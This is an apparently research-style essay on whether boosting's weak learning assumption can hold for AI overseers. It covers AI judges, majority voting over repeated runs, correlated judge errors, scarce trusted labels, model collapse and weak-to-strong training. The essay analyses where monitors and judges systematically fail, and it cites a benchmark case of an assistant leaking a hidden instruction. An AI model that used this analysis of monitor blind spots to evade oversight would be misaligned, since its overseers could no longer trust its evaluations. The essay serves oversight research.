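A different agnostic condition avoids that loss. As Noarov and Roth describe it, *Online Agnostic Boosting via Regret Minimization* (2020) assumes that the learner gets a fixed fraction of the best rule's score, which is the weight of the examples the rule gets right minus the weight of those it gets wrong. If the best rule is right 80% of the time, its score is 0.6, and a learner that gets a tenth of this is right 53% of the time. Boosting that learner is guaranteed to approach 80% accuracy, but no more. When no rule does better than chance, the condition requires nothing of the learner, so random labels cannot violate it.

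### Combinations other than a vote

The minimax equivalence concerns weighted votes, and other ways of combining rules can succeed when every weighted vote fails. In the four-input example, two of the three rules are right on each common input, and all three are wrong on the rare one. Following the majority, but reversing the answer when it is unanimous, therefore gives the right answer on all four inputs. Alon and colleagues observe that some function of the rules' answers fits all the training examples if and only if, for every pair of examples with opposite labels, at least one rule gives the two examples different answers.

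This requirement is much weaker than an edge on every distribution, but meeting it guarantees nothing about new inputs. The instruction to reverse unanimous verdicts rests on a single training example, and would be badly wrong if that example were mislabelled. Alon and colleagues prove a bound for new inputs that gets worse as the combining function becomes more complex. They still assume an edge on every distribution over the sample, and use the extra freedom in combining rules to reduce the number of calls to the learner. With sufficiently simple rules, that number grows with 1/γ instead of 1/γ².

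### Chance with more than two labels

With two labels, a random guess is right half the time, and with k labels it is right 1/k of the time. Brukhim and colleagues show that with more than two labels, beating 1/k on every distribution is not enough for boosting. Their example has three inputs, a, b and c, with the correct labels 1, 2 and 3. There are two rules. Both label c correctly, but one labels a and b as 1 and the other labels them both as 2. On any distribution, one of the two rules is right at least half the time, which is well above 1/3. But each rule gives a and b the same label, so no combination of the rules can be right on both, and accuracy on the three inputs cannot exceed 2/3.

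Requiring more than 50% accuracy on every distribution would solve this, but Mukherjee and Schapire (2011), in *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting*, point out that it is too strict when there are many labels. The correct label only has to get more votes than each rival, and 40% of the vote beats two rivals with 30% each. In their framework, the booster sets a separate penalty for each wrong label on each input, and the learner has to do better than a slightly improved random guess. If the penalty is 1 for labelling a as 2 or b as 1, and 0 for everything else, each of the two rules above gets a penalty of 1, while a uniform guess averages 2/3, so the rules are worse than chance by this measure. There are many ways to guess at random among several labels, and each gives its own condition. They prove that any one of these conditions is enough for boosting, and that every problem on which boosting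 can succeed satisfies at least one of them.

Brukhim and colleagues use a simpler condition. The learner gets a list of candidate labels for each input, and whenever the lists contain the correct labels, it must do better than guessing at random from them. This must hold for every list length of two or more. If inputs a and b have equal weight and both have the list {1, 2}, each rule is right exactly half the time. That is no better than guessing, so the pair of rules correctly fails the condition.

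Even the 1/k condition can rule labels out. If boosting gives the correct label more than 1/k of the votes on every training example, the label with the fewest votes must be wrong. In the example, an equal vote on input a gives labels 1 and 2 half the votes each, which rules out label 3. Brukhim and colleagues' algorithm shortens the lists of possible labels in this way until two remain, and ordinary boosting can then choose between them.

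### Chance with unequal costs

The chance baseline also changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose missing a disease has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. Guessing "ill" with probability p gives an expected loss of 10(1 − p) on an ill patient and p on a healthy one. These are equal at p = 10/11, where the expected loss is about 0.91 whatever the mix of patients. In general, if a false positive has loss w₊ and a false negative has loss w₋, the lowest expected loss that random guessing can guarantee is w₊w₋/(w₊ + w₋), which is 1/2 when both losses are 1.

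*Of Dice and Games* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with two labels, boosting can make the cost as small as desired if the learner guarantees a cost below this threshold on every distribution. A guarantee at or above the threshold is worthless, because a biased coin achieves it for every problem. A low average cost on the original distribution is not enough. For example, if 1% of patients are ill, calling everyone healthy has an average cost of only 0.1, far below the threshold of 0.91, but the average cost is 10 on a distribution of only ill patients.

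The assumption can also set separate limits on false positives and false negatives. Suppose a learner guarantees, on every distribution, that at most 10% of inputs are false positives and at most 40% are false negatives. This is better than a coin can do, even though the limits add up to 50%. If two thirds of the inputs are positive, a coin must land on "positive" at most 30% of the time to meet the first limit and at least 40% of the time to meet the second, so no coin can meet both. For limits e₊ and e₋, Bressan and colleagues show that a coin can meet both on every distribution only if √e₊ + √e₋ is at least 1. Here the sum is 0.95, so boosting can reduce both kinds of mistake as far as desired.

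With k > 2 labels, there is no longer a single threshold. If all mistakes count equally, the thresholds are error rates of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to (k − 1)/k. Boosting can take a learner from just below one threshold down to the next, but no further. For example, with three labels, boosting can reduce a guaranteed error of 0.6 to 0.5, but the error may stay there without a better guarantee.

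## What would the assumption demand of an overseer?

A weak learner returns a rule and an overseer returns a verdict, so to apply the weak learning assumption to an overseer, we must first decide whether the overseer acts as the rule or the learner. If it acts as the rule, it is a fixed judge, and reweighting the data does not change how it judges each input. If it acts as the learner, someone shows it the inputs it got wrong and it returns with a different way of judging. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) makes a similar distinction between AdaBoost's weak learners, which see labelled examples, and its own experts, which are "static". The assumption is much harder for a fixed judge to meet than for a learner.

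### The overseer as a fixed judge

Most overseers are partly random. A language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, and a review team's verdict may depend on who is on duty. The per-input success rate p(x) is the probability, over this randomness, that the overseer judges input x correctly. The overseer's accuracy on a distribution D is the weighted average Σ D(x)·p(x).

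*A fixed judge has an edge of at least γ on every distribution exactly when p(x) is at least 1/2 + γ on every input.*

If p(x) is at least 1/2 + γ on every input, then any weighted average of these values is also at least 1/2 + γ. Conversely, suppose the judge has the edge on every distribution. For any input x, one such distribution puts all its weight on x. The judge's accuracy on that distribution is p(x), so p(x) must be at least 1/2 + γ.

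Boosting has to account for distributions that put all their weight on one input. In *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting*, Karbasi and Larsen (2023) build a weak learner that reveals as little information as possible, and they have to add extra rules in case the algorithm queries one point at a time.

If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, its probability p(x) of being correct on input x is either 0 or 1, so it would have to be correct on every input. A judge whose verdicts vary randomly needs a probability of only, say, 51%, but it needs at least that on every input.

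A judge that meets this condition doesn't need boosting. The minimax theorem guarantees a random choice among rules that is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ on every input, and this judge already has that accuracy. Running it k times on the same input and taking the majority verdict gives an error of at most exp(−2kγ²), the same expression as in AdaBoost's training bound, so enough runs make the error as small as desired on every input. This is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, applied to one input at a time. *Jury Theorems* gives its two conditions, that each voter is right more than half the time and that the voters are independent, and calls the independence condition highly problematic.

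Repeated runs of one judge have to be independent once the input is fixed. Liu (2026) states this assumption in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* and notes that feedback between calls can break it. The assumption also fails when a human reviewer remembers an earlier verdict.

Using several different judges does not guarantee independence either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, so together they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Among the most accurate judges, the correlation is 0.56, and they make the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some correlation appears whenever judges find the same inputs hard, even if their errors on each input are independent.

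### A judge that is right 90.5% of the time

Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on the easy 94% of inputs and 20% of the time on the hard 6%. Its average accuracy is 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 90.5%. The table shows how a majority vote of independent runs of the judge performs.

| Runs in the vote | Right on an easy input | Right on a hard input | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 90.5% |
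| 3 | 99.3% | 10.4% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 9 | 99.997% | 2.0% | 94.1% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 0.04% | 94.0% |

Voting helps at first because it corrects the judge's occasional mistakes on easy inputs. After five runs, hardly any of those mistakes are left, but adding runs keeps lowering accuracy on hard inputs, which a single run sometimes gets right by luck. With 25 runs, the vote almost never gets a hard input right. Its wrong answers also look convincing, because about 20 of the 25 runs on a hard input give the wrong answer.

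In general, as Liu shows, the accuracy of the vote tends to the share of inputs on which p(x) is above 1/2, plus half the share on which it is exactly 1/2. The average accuracy of a single run doesn't determine this limit. A judge that is right 90.5% of the time on every input has the same average as the one in the table, but the accuracy of its vote tends to 100%. A judge that is always right on 90.5% of inputs and always wrong on the rest gains nothing from voting.

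Running the judge twice on each input gives more information if the correct answers are known. The judge in the table is wrong on both runs for 4.1% of inputs, compared with 0.9% for the uniform judge. Even so, Liu's bounds show that a judge with the same results on pairs of runs as the one in the table could have a limit anywhere between about 84% and 100%.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall in a real judge. In its benchmark, a judge decides whether an AI system's output meets one stated requirement, and the judge's answer is compared with a human label. On coding tasks, the researchers ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, nine times on each item. Compared with a single run, its score was 0.6 points higher with three votes and 3.6 points lower with nine.

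On 80.2% of the items, the model was right in most of its nine runs. On the other 19.8%, single runs were right 10.5% of the time, majority votes of three runs 6.5% and votes of seven 2.4%. Votes of nine were never right on these items, because Peng and colleagues sorted the items using the same nine runs. Nine runs are also too few to sort every item correctly, since an item with p(x) = 0.6 would land in the lower group about a quarter of the time. But 10.5% is so far below one half that the model must usually err on most items in that group. The other five models they tested this way scored higher with nine votes than with one.

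### Reweighting a judge that does not change

If the hard inputs have weight q, the judge in the table is right with probability 0.95 − 0.75q. This falls to 50% at q = 0.6 and to 20% when all the weight is on hard inputs. Capping the weights, as smooth boosting does, keeps q below 0.6 only if the share κ is above 10%. With such a cap, the judge has an edge on every allowed distribution, but its vote is still wrong on 6% of inputs.

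AdaBoost does worse with this judge than a simple vote among the judge's runs. Suppose AdaBoost has the correct labels for a set of inputs large enough that chance fluctuations don't matter. Each round gives it one more independent run, because the judge ignores the weights. Over the first five rounds, the hard inputs' weight rises from 6% to 26%, 46%, 54% and 57%, approaching 60%, and the judge's accuracy on the reweighted data falls from 90.5% to 75.6%, 60.6%, 54.4% and 51.9%. AdaBoost therefore gives these runs vote weights of 1.13, 0.56, 0.22, 0.09 and 0.04. The weights of all runs after the first add up to only about 0.94, however many rounds follow, so the first run always decides the outcome. AdaBoost is therefore 90.5% accurate, while an equal vote among 25 runs is 94% accurate.

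On a hard input, where p(x) is below 1/2, a vote among independent runs is right at most as often as a single run, whatever the non-negative weights.

If a judge is right on only 20% of the hard inputs, reversing its verdicts on them would make it right on 80%. Reversing the 25-run vote on the hard inputs alone would make the vote right on nearly everything. But this requires identifying the hard inputs very accurately. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of the hard inputs and 90% of the easy ones. Reversing the vote wherever the detector flags an input corrects 5.4% of all verdicts and makes 9.4% wrong, so overall accuracy falls from 94% to 90%. Even a detector that catches every hard input lowers accuracy if it also flags more than 6.4% of the easy ones.

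### The overseer as a learner

An overseer acting as the weak learner may return a different rule for each distribution. If it meets the assumption, the minimax theorem implies that some weighted vote among those rules is right on every input, although no single rule has to have accuracy above 1/2 on every distribution.

An item in Peng and colleagues' benchmark shows how a new rule might help. The item requires a coding assistant to avoid revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant correctly refuses to paste a secret key into the chat, but in refusing it names a hidden instruction that it had been told not to mention. The AI judge marked the requirement as met because the assistant had protected the key, but the human label is "not met".

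Suppose the hard inputs in the 94/6 example are cases like this one, and the judge responds to seeing its mistakes by adopting a new instruction to treat any mention of a hidden rule as a violation. It is now right on 90% of the hard inputs, but it has become too suspicious and is right on only 60% of the easy ones. Its accuracy on the natural distribution is 61.8%, far worse than with the old instruction. The new instruction is still what boosting needs, because it is more accurate than the old one once the hard inputs have more than a third of the weight.

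If each run uses the old instruction with probability 2/7 and the new one with probability 5/7, it is right 70% of the time on both easy and hard inputs. This mixture is a fixed judge with an edge of 0.2 on every distribution. A vote of 25 such runs is right about 98.3% of the time on every input, whereas the old instruction alone could not get past 94% overall without sacrificing accuracy on the hard inputs.

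No such mixture exists if every rule the overseer could adopt is usually wrong on the same input, as with the fourth input in the earlier three-rule example.

### What can change an overseer's rules

The instructions are the easiest thing to change. Peng and colleagues compared a default prompt with a strict one, which accepts only explicit and complete fulfilment, and a flexible one, which accepts equivalent wording. On coding tasks, the strict prompt lowered one model's score by 9.2 points and raised another's by 11.8. These are changes in an average, so they don't establish that accuracy on any particular hard input rose above 1/2. Peng and colleagues also found opposite kinds of error, which suggests that one prompt will rarely be enough. Some judges accept partial evidence as full compliance, and others invent requirements that the task never stated. Stricter instructions should reduce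 the first kind of error and increase the second. A vote among prompts with opposite faults could still judge both kinds of case correctly.

Using several models also adds rules. Peng and colleagues found that three leading judges shared only 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding tasks. These low overlaps may still be compatible with the strong correlations in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Two independent judges that each err on a tenth of items would share about 5% of their combined errors, so an overlap of 16% or 20% is well above chance, though small in absolute terms.

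More time per question also matters. When Peng and colleagues asked for verdicts on four or five requirements in one call, every model they tested lost accuracy on coding tasks, often by more than ten points. A model that judges one question at a time is effectively a different rule from the same model judging five at once. Tools can matter more. An overseer that can run a program can use rules that no instruction could produce in one that can only read it, so the assumption might hold with the tool and fail without it.

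Retraining is the closest match to textbook boosting. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) trains a series of weak models, each on data reweighted towards its predecessors' mistakes, to supervise a stronger model. *EnsemW2S* (2025) also describes using AdaBoost this way, with language models as weak teachers that then vote on hard questions. A large model can often memorize its training examples and so beat chance on every reweighting of them. But memorizing them doesn't help it with new inputs, so meeting the assumption this way is no use to an overseer.

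Learning from mistakes also takes longer than voting, because each new rule in boosting depends on the mistakes of the earlier ones, whereas independent runs of a fixed judge can all happen at once. Karbasi and Larsen prove that boosting in significantly fewer than (ln m)/γ rounds, where m is the number of training examples, requires exponentially many calls to the learner in each round. With 1,000 examples and an edge γ of 0.01, (ln m)/γ is about 690. It is feasible to fine-tune a small model for hundreds of successive rounds, but not to retrain a human reviewer that many times.

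### Where would the true labels come from?

AdaBoost needs the true labels in every round, but people want overseers for tasks where such labels are scarce. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei note in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) that human judgement fails as a training signal when the task is too complicated for a human to evaluate directly.

Boosting against the overseer's own majority verdicts would reproduce its mistakes with no measured errors. In the 94/6 example, 6% of these labels would be wrong, all of them on the hard inputs. Measured against them, the judge is right 95% of the time on easy inputs and 80% on hard ones, so it appears to have an edge of at least 0.3 on every distribution. Any fixed judge would appear to have an edge, as long as its verdicts on each input don't split exactly evenly, because it agrees with its own majority more than half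 the time.

Examining the verdicts more closely can't fix this. Suppose a second judge is right 95% of the time on the same easy inputs and 80% of the time on the rest. On the rest, repeated runs of either judge split about 80 to 20, but the majority is wrong for the first judge and right for the second. If the correct answers are unknown, the two judges' verdicts look the same, so there is no way to tell from them whether to trust the majority or reverse it.

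Random labelling errors, like the flips Kalai and Servedio studied, are less harmful because independent relabelling can average them out. An overseer repeats its mistakes on hard inputs, so asking it again produces the same wrong label.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses a small set of trusted labels to choose between majority voting and more specialized ways of combining judges. Boosting needs more labels, because it can put weight only on labeled inputs. Suppose an overseer fails on a kind of input that makes up one in a thousand inputs. A random set of 1,000 trusted examples has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind, and then no reweighting of the set would reveal the failure.

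Trusted labels also take a lot of skilled work to produce and are not fully reliable. After excluding requirements that were too ambiguous to check, Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours of skilled work to label 2,458 items, or about twelve minutes each. Two groups of annotators, working independently, disagreed on 9.6% of the items before settling on a final label, about as often as the judge in the 94/6 example is wrong.

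## Do language models and human labellers keep an edge when the data are reweighted?

Between 2023 and 2025, several groups used language models in boosting loops and gave more weight to the examples the models got wrong. The models' edge usually shrank within a few rounds. It held up best when researchers could discard failed attempts or make more attempts on each remaining case, and both methods require known correct answers. None of these groups tested human labellers in the loop, so claims about a human edge still rest on argument.

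### Rules written by GPT-3

In *Language models are weak learners*, Manikandan, Jiang and Kolter (2023) had GPT-3 write the rules for AdaBoost, a method they call Summary Boosting. They used the 13-billion-parameter version, which is far weaker than current models, and tested it on 18 small data tables with between 73 and 846 rows. The tasks included telling ill hamsters from healthy ones and predicting whether a patient survived five years after breast cancer surgery.

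1. GPT-3 turns each row of the table into a short description, with numbers replaced by words such as "low" or "very high".
2. In each round, the algorithm draws a sample of descriptions that fits into GPT-3's input limit. Heavier examples are more likely to be in the sample.
3. GPT-3 summarizes what distinguishes the classes in the sample. This summary is the rule. To classify a new row, GPT-3 reads the summary and the row's description and names a class.
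4. AdaBoost measures the summary's weighted error on all the training examples and continues as usual.

Boosting had a lower test error than the best single summary on 17 of the 18 tables and tied on the other. It compared less favourably with XGBoost, a popular library that boosts decision trees.

| Task | Rows | Best single summary | Summary Boosting | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamster health | 73 | 36.0% | 20.7% | 41.1% |
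| Type of delivery | 80 | 35.0% | 30.0% | 41.2% |
| Survival after surgery | 306 | 27.7% | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| Type of wine | 178 | 47.5% | 32.0% | 4.0% |
| Type of customer | 440 | 34.9% | 33.0% | 9.8% |
| Diabetes risk | 768 | 36.0% | 34.4% | 23.4% |

Summary Boosting beat XGBoost on six tables, none with more than 306 rows. The test sets were tiny. On the hamster table, Summary Boosting made about six mistakes on 29 animals and XGBoost made about twelve, averaged over three runs. Manikandan and colleagues attribute the good results on small tables to GPT-3's general knowledge, and its predictions did get worse when they hid the column names. GPT-3 was poor at tables of continuous measurements, such as the chemical analyses of the wines.

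The algorithm discards any GPT-3 summary whose weighted error reaches 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and requests another, so GPT-3 does not have to beat chance every time. With two classes this is the usual error limit of 1/2, but with more classes it requires only accuracy above 1/K, which is too weak in general. In practice, Manikandan and colleagues set stricter limits of about 0.42 for two classes and 0.51 for three. They also rejected summaries that put every example in the same class. Only about one summary in three was meaningful, and in their worked example, a table with 175 rows, the algorithm needed an average of 25 tries per round.

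Retrying is legitimate because the definition of a weak learner allows a fixed probability of failure on each call. A learner that succeeds once in 25 tries can still qualify. But its chance of success has to stay above some fixed level as the weights change, and the procedure doesn't guarantee this because the filter can only keep attempts that already have an edge.

Some rules will also pass the filter by luck. Half of the 175 rows, about 88, are for training. If these rows had equal weight and a rule's answers were random, its error would be 42% or less about 5% of the time. Among 25 such rules, the chance that at least one passes is about 76%, and it is higher when a few rows hold most of the weight. A lucky rule has a real edge on the training examples, so it counts towards the training-error bound, but it is useless on new examples. The lower test errors suggest that many of the summaries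 were better than random guessing. Still, passing the filter is weak evidence that GPT-3 had learned anything from the reweighted data.

Manikandan and colleagues expected the summaries to lose their edge on larger tables. Each summary is based on a small sample, so after enough rounds, new summaries may no longer reduce the weighted error over all the training examples. They hoped more powerful models would solve this, but a newer model, ChatGPT, had mixed results in their trial. It did better than GPT-3 on several numerical tables, but on some medical tables the training error stopped falling after a few rounds. These tables include patients whose outcomes contradict common medical beliefs. Boosting puts more and more weight on such patients, while ChatGPT's summaries mostly kept to the common beliefs.

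They blame the way OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human preferences, but the trial doesn't isolate this cause, since ChatGPT differs from the older model in other ways. Whatever the cause, the result matters for oversight because it shows that a model with better general knowledge can have a smaller edge on the reweighted data, which consist of the cases where its general knowledge is wrong.

### A labeller that is right some of the time

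A language model's training data often include answers written by an earlier version of the same model. Repeating this can make the model worse, an effect called model collapse. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, used ideas from boosting to work out how much outside help is enough to prevent collapse. In their analysis, the help comes from a β-weak labeller, which answers at least a share β of any set of prompts correctly. The labeller doesn't have to know which of its answers are right, and the right ones may all be on the easiest prompts in the set.

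Each round of their algorithm has four steps.

1. The current model makes k attempts at every prompt, and a quality check finds a correct attempt if there is one.
2. The labeller answers the prompts on which all k attempts failed.
3. The correct attempts join the training data, along with all of the labeller's answers, right or wrong. The labeller's answers in each round share a fixed total weight α, so each one weighs more when there are fewer of them.
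4. The next model trains on all the data collected so far.

They assume that training is perfect, meaning the model reproduces the proportions in its data. If correct answers have a quarter of the weight on a prompt, the model answers that prompt correctly a quarter of the time. This reverses the usual setup in boosting, where the data are good and the learner is weak.

Suppose the labeller first answers a prompt correctly in round 20, after 19 wrong answers. The set of failed prompts has been shrinking, so this answer gets more weight than any earlier one. Amin and colleagues prove that the next model will answer the prompt correctly with probability at least β. If the model makes enough attempts, at least one is very likely to be correct, and the quality check adds it to the training data. Correct answers then accumulate, and the prompt never goes back to the labeller.

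The set of failed prompts therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − β per round. If β is 0.1, fewer than 1% of the prompts are left after 44 rounds. The final model also has to outweigh the old wrong answers, which takes longer. To get the error down to ε, the theorem requires

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds. If α equals ε, the number of rounds grows in proportion to log(1/ε)/β. With β = 0.1 and ε = 1%, that means 74 rounds, and for 1,000 prompts the model has to make 156 attempts at each prompt in each round.

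The number of rounds needed grows with 1/γ² for AdaBoost but only with 1/β for this algorithm, because of its quality check. A labeller that is right 10% of the time would be useless in a vote, because its wrong answers could easily outvote its right ones. With a reliable check, one correct answer is enough, however many wrong ones surround it, so the labeller has to beat a baseline of zero instead of one half.

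Amin and colleagues assume that answers can be checked easily and unambiguously, which is reasonable for arithmetic with known answers or for programs with tests. They suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. Their algorithm uses a perfect judge to produce a good answerer, but oversight lacks such a judge.

### Very small sets of prompts

Read literally, the definition of a β-weak labeller is very strict on small sets. In a set with one prompt, the share of correct answers is either 0 or 1, and 0 is less than β, so the labeller has to be right. Anyone with such a labeller could skip the algorithm and get every answer right by submitting the prompts one at a time.

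The labeller may answer the same prompt differently in different sets, so it can still make mistakes when a set contains many prompts. If its answers did not depend on the rest of the set, as with a fixed judge, the condition would not allow it any mistakes. For a labeller whose answers vary randomly, the natural version of the condition is an average success rate of at least β on every set, which means a success rate p(x) of at least β on each prompt. A judge without a quality check needs at least 1/2 + γ instead of β.

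The proof requires less of the labeller than the definition does. It uses the labeller only on the leftover sets of prompts, and it needs the share β only until the leftover set has shrunk to ε/2 of all prompts. With 1,000 prompts and ε = 1%, the theorem would still hold if the labeller failed completely on sets of five or fewer. Smooth boosting also accepts a small remaining error so that the weak learner never has to work on distributions concentrated on a few examples.

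### When the easy prompts are gone

A simpler way to use a labeller and a quality check is to keep the correct answers and ask again about the rest. Amin and colleagues point out that this would take about as many rounds as their algorithm, but argue that it would fail in practice because they expect a "precipitous drop" in the labeller's yield. Suppose human labellers can solve the easiest 30% of a set of coding problems. Similarly qualified people will then solve far fewer than 30% of the remaining problems, since the easy ones are gone.

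The every-distribution assumption forbids this drop, and their own algorithm also sends the labeller only the prompts that are left over. They offer two reasons to hope that β will hold up anyway. First, as the model improves, it produces answers that are nearly right, which a human can repair more easily than writing new ones from scratch. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Second, the labeller can have a fixed budget per round, so it spends more effort on each prompt when fewer are left.

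The experiment tested the budget with a simulated labeller, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that was also the starting point for the model in training. The training set was 7,000 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The labeller had 56,000 attempts per round, or eight per problem if every problem needed an answer. If each attempt at a hard problem succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts is about 15%. If only 1,000 problems remain, the labeller has 56 attempts at each, and the chance rises to 68%.

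More attempts help only if something picks out the correct ones. In the main version of the experiment, the simulated labeller returned its correct attempts whenever it had any, and a wrong one otherwise. Choosing them requires the answer key, although the theory doesn't require checking the labeller's answers. In a harsher version, the labeller returned equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so half of its data were guaranteed to be correct.

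Amin and colleagues measured the effect of focusing on hard problems by comparing the full algorithm with a variant in which the labeller answered the same number of randomly chosen problems. They also ran a version with no labeller, in which the model trained only on its own correct attempts. They repeated these comparisons on MBPP, a set of Python programming problems, using 374 of them for training. The table shows accuracy after five rounds, with the main version of the labeller.

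| | Focused on failures | Random problems | No labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, training problems | 57.4% | 54.2% | 49.7% |
| GSM8K, new problems | 44.6% | 42.0% | 37.1% |
| MBPP, training problems | 69.0% | 59.9% | 62.6% |
| MBPP, new problems | 32.8% | 33.4% | 32.0% |

Before any training, the model solved 21.9% of the new GSM8K problems and 27.4% of the new MBPP problems. Focusing raised accuracy on the training problems for both tasks, which are the only problems the theory covers. On new problems, it raised accuracy by 2.6 points on GSM8K and lowered it by 0.6 on MBPP. With the harsher version of the labeller, the gain on GSM8K was 1.2 points and the loss on MBPP was 0.2. Amin and colleagues think MBPP may have too few training problems for the model to generalize. Most of the improvement on new GSM8K problems came from having a labeller at all, and less came from sending it the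 failures.

They also tracked the labeller's accuracy from round to round. With focusing, it stayed roughly constant on GSM8K but fell on MBPP, so the fixed budget kept β steady on only one of the two tasks. When the labeller answered random problems instead, its accuracy rose because it had more attempts at each problem and the problems did not get harder.

Even on GSM8K, the labeller needed more attempts per problem to keep its accuracy level. The untrained model solves 62.6% of the training problems in at least one of eight attempts, which leaves about 2,600 problems and gives the labeller about 21 attempts at each. The final model solves 84.3%, which leaves about 1,100 problems and about 51 attempts at each. If the labeller solves the same share of problems with more than twice as many attempts, its chance of success per attempt must have fallen by more than half. On MBPP, the attempts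 per problem rose from about 106 to 200, but accuracy still fell.

This kind of budget could also work for human reviewers, who can spend an hour on a hard case instead of five minutes. But the effort per case rises steeply as fewer cases remain. With 1% of the GSM8K problems left, the labeller would make 800 attempts at each one, and no number of attempts will solve a problem with a success rate of zero.

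### Boosting the teacher

OpenAI's superalignment team introduced weak-to-strong training in 2023 as a way to study how humans might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model plays the human. It learns a task from correct labels and then labels new questions, making mistakes. A larger model, the student, learns from these flawed labels. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered,

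(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. A value of 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm, and a negative value means that the student ended up worse than its teacher.

Better teachers usually produce better students, which is a reason to try boosting the teacher. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* has one of the clearest records of what happens to individual models in a boosting loop. The teachers were copies of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They had to judge whether answers to science exam questions were right. Half of the answers were right, so chance is 50%. The paper tests AdaBoost and gradient boosting, in which each new model corrects the accumulated errors of the earlier ones.

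| Accuracy of each new model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 68.5% | 63.8% | 52.0% | | |
| Gradient boosting | 69.2% | 68.9% | 66.8% | 62.0% | 54.2% |

These figures appear to be ordinary accuracies, not accuracies on the reweighted data, so a low figure doesn't by itself prove that the edge has gone. But the later AdaBoost models' training loss on the reweighted examples was also hard to reduce, which suggests that their edge there was small too. The researchers attribute this to the models concentrating on a few difficult questions and failing to learn the general pattern.

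Combining three AdaBoost models gave an accuracy of 68.6%, compared with 68.5% for the first alone. The students did no better with the boosted teacher, and the largest student's accuracy fell to 67.6%, from 68.5% with the single teacher. Bagging, which trains each model on a random resample of the data and needs no edge on hard examples, worked better. A vote among 17 such models raised the small teacher's accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%, so averaging out random mistakes helped this weak learner more than trying to correct systematic ones.

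*EnsemW2S* adapts AdaBoost to text generation by treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate example. With a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, an error limit of 1/2 may be too strict for a small model, and a random guess is too easy to beat. The method uses a different baseline, ε_pre, which is the model's error before any fine-tuning. A new model has to have a weighted error ε_t below ε_pre, and its vote is

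α_t = ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t) − ln((1 − ε_pre)/ε_pre).

If ε_pre is 0.6, a model that is wrong on 55% of the reweighted tokens gets a positive vote of about 0.20. The reweighting raises the last model's weighted error to ε_pre, whereas AdaBoost would raise it to 1/2. Boosting stops when a new model has a weighted error of at least ε_pre.

This makes it easier for a model to qualify but weakens the guarantee. When ε_pre is above 1/2, the earlier pair of rules, which each give inputs a and b the same label, would pass the test on every distribution, although no combination of them can be right on both inputs. *EnsemW2S* includes a theorem that the training error shrinks exponentially under the new condition, but the bound doesn't work as stated. It is a product of the totals Z_t used to normalize the weights, and each Z_t is supposed to be below 1. But the method's update rule raises the weights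 of wrong tokens and leaves the others unchanged, so Z_t is above 1 whenever the vote is positive.

In practice, the gains were modest. The experiments combined at most five teachers, all Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters. On questions like those in training, the combination raised accuracy from 54.0% to 57.0% on ARC, a set of science questions, and from 61.7% to 64.0% on multiple-choice maths. When the teachers trained on easy questions and the test used harder ones, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 45.8% on ARC and from 33.0% to 37.0% on maths. The gains on harder questions are encouraging, but five rounds are too few to establish that the edge would last. The larger models still did better than GPT-2, whose edge under AdaBoost ran out after three rounds.

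### What the student already knows

Weak-to-strong training can succeed even if the teacher has no lasting edge, because the student brings knowledge of its own. The single-teacher results in *EnsemW2S* illustrate this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, tested on questions harder than those the teacher trained on.

| Harder questions | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
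|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 43.0% | 34.0% | 45.4% | 51.2% | 29% |
| Quartz | 81.0% | 56.1% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 35% |
| Maths | 33.0% | 26.7% | 55.9% | 60.9% | 82% |

The student starts out worse than its teacher and ends up better. On maths, the teacher gets a third of the hard questions right and the student gets more than half. The student improves because training brings out abilities it gained from pretraining on a large body of general text. It also trains on correct labels for the easy questions, which helps, alongside the teacher's labels for the hard ones. The method doesn't reweight the data or amplify the teacher's edge.

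A student's pretrained knowledge helps less when its teacher labels unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) used a small image classifier trained on ordinary photographs as the teacher. The student was a much stronger vision model, pretrained without labels, and only its final classification layer learned from the teacher. The student did better than the teacher when the teacher labelled ordinary photographs. When the teacher labelled corrupted versions of similar photographs, the student did worse than the teacher for 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

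A likely explanation is that pretraining teaches the student which images resemble each other, but not what to call them. If the teacher's mistakes are scattered, most labels within a group of similar images are still correct, and the student learns the right name for the group. If the teacher mislabels most of a group in the same way, the student learns the wrong name and may apply it even to images the teacher labelled correctly. The student therefore acts a little like a majority vote over similar inputs, and like the vote, it can fail when most of the labels share the same mistake.

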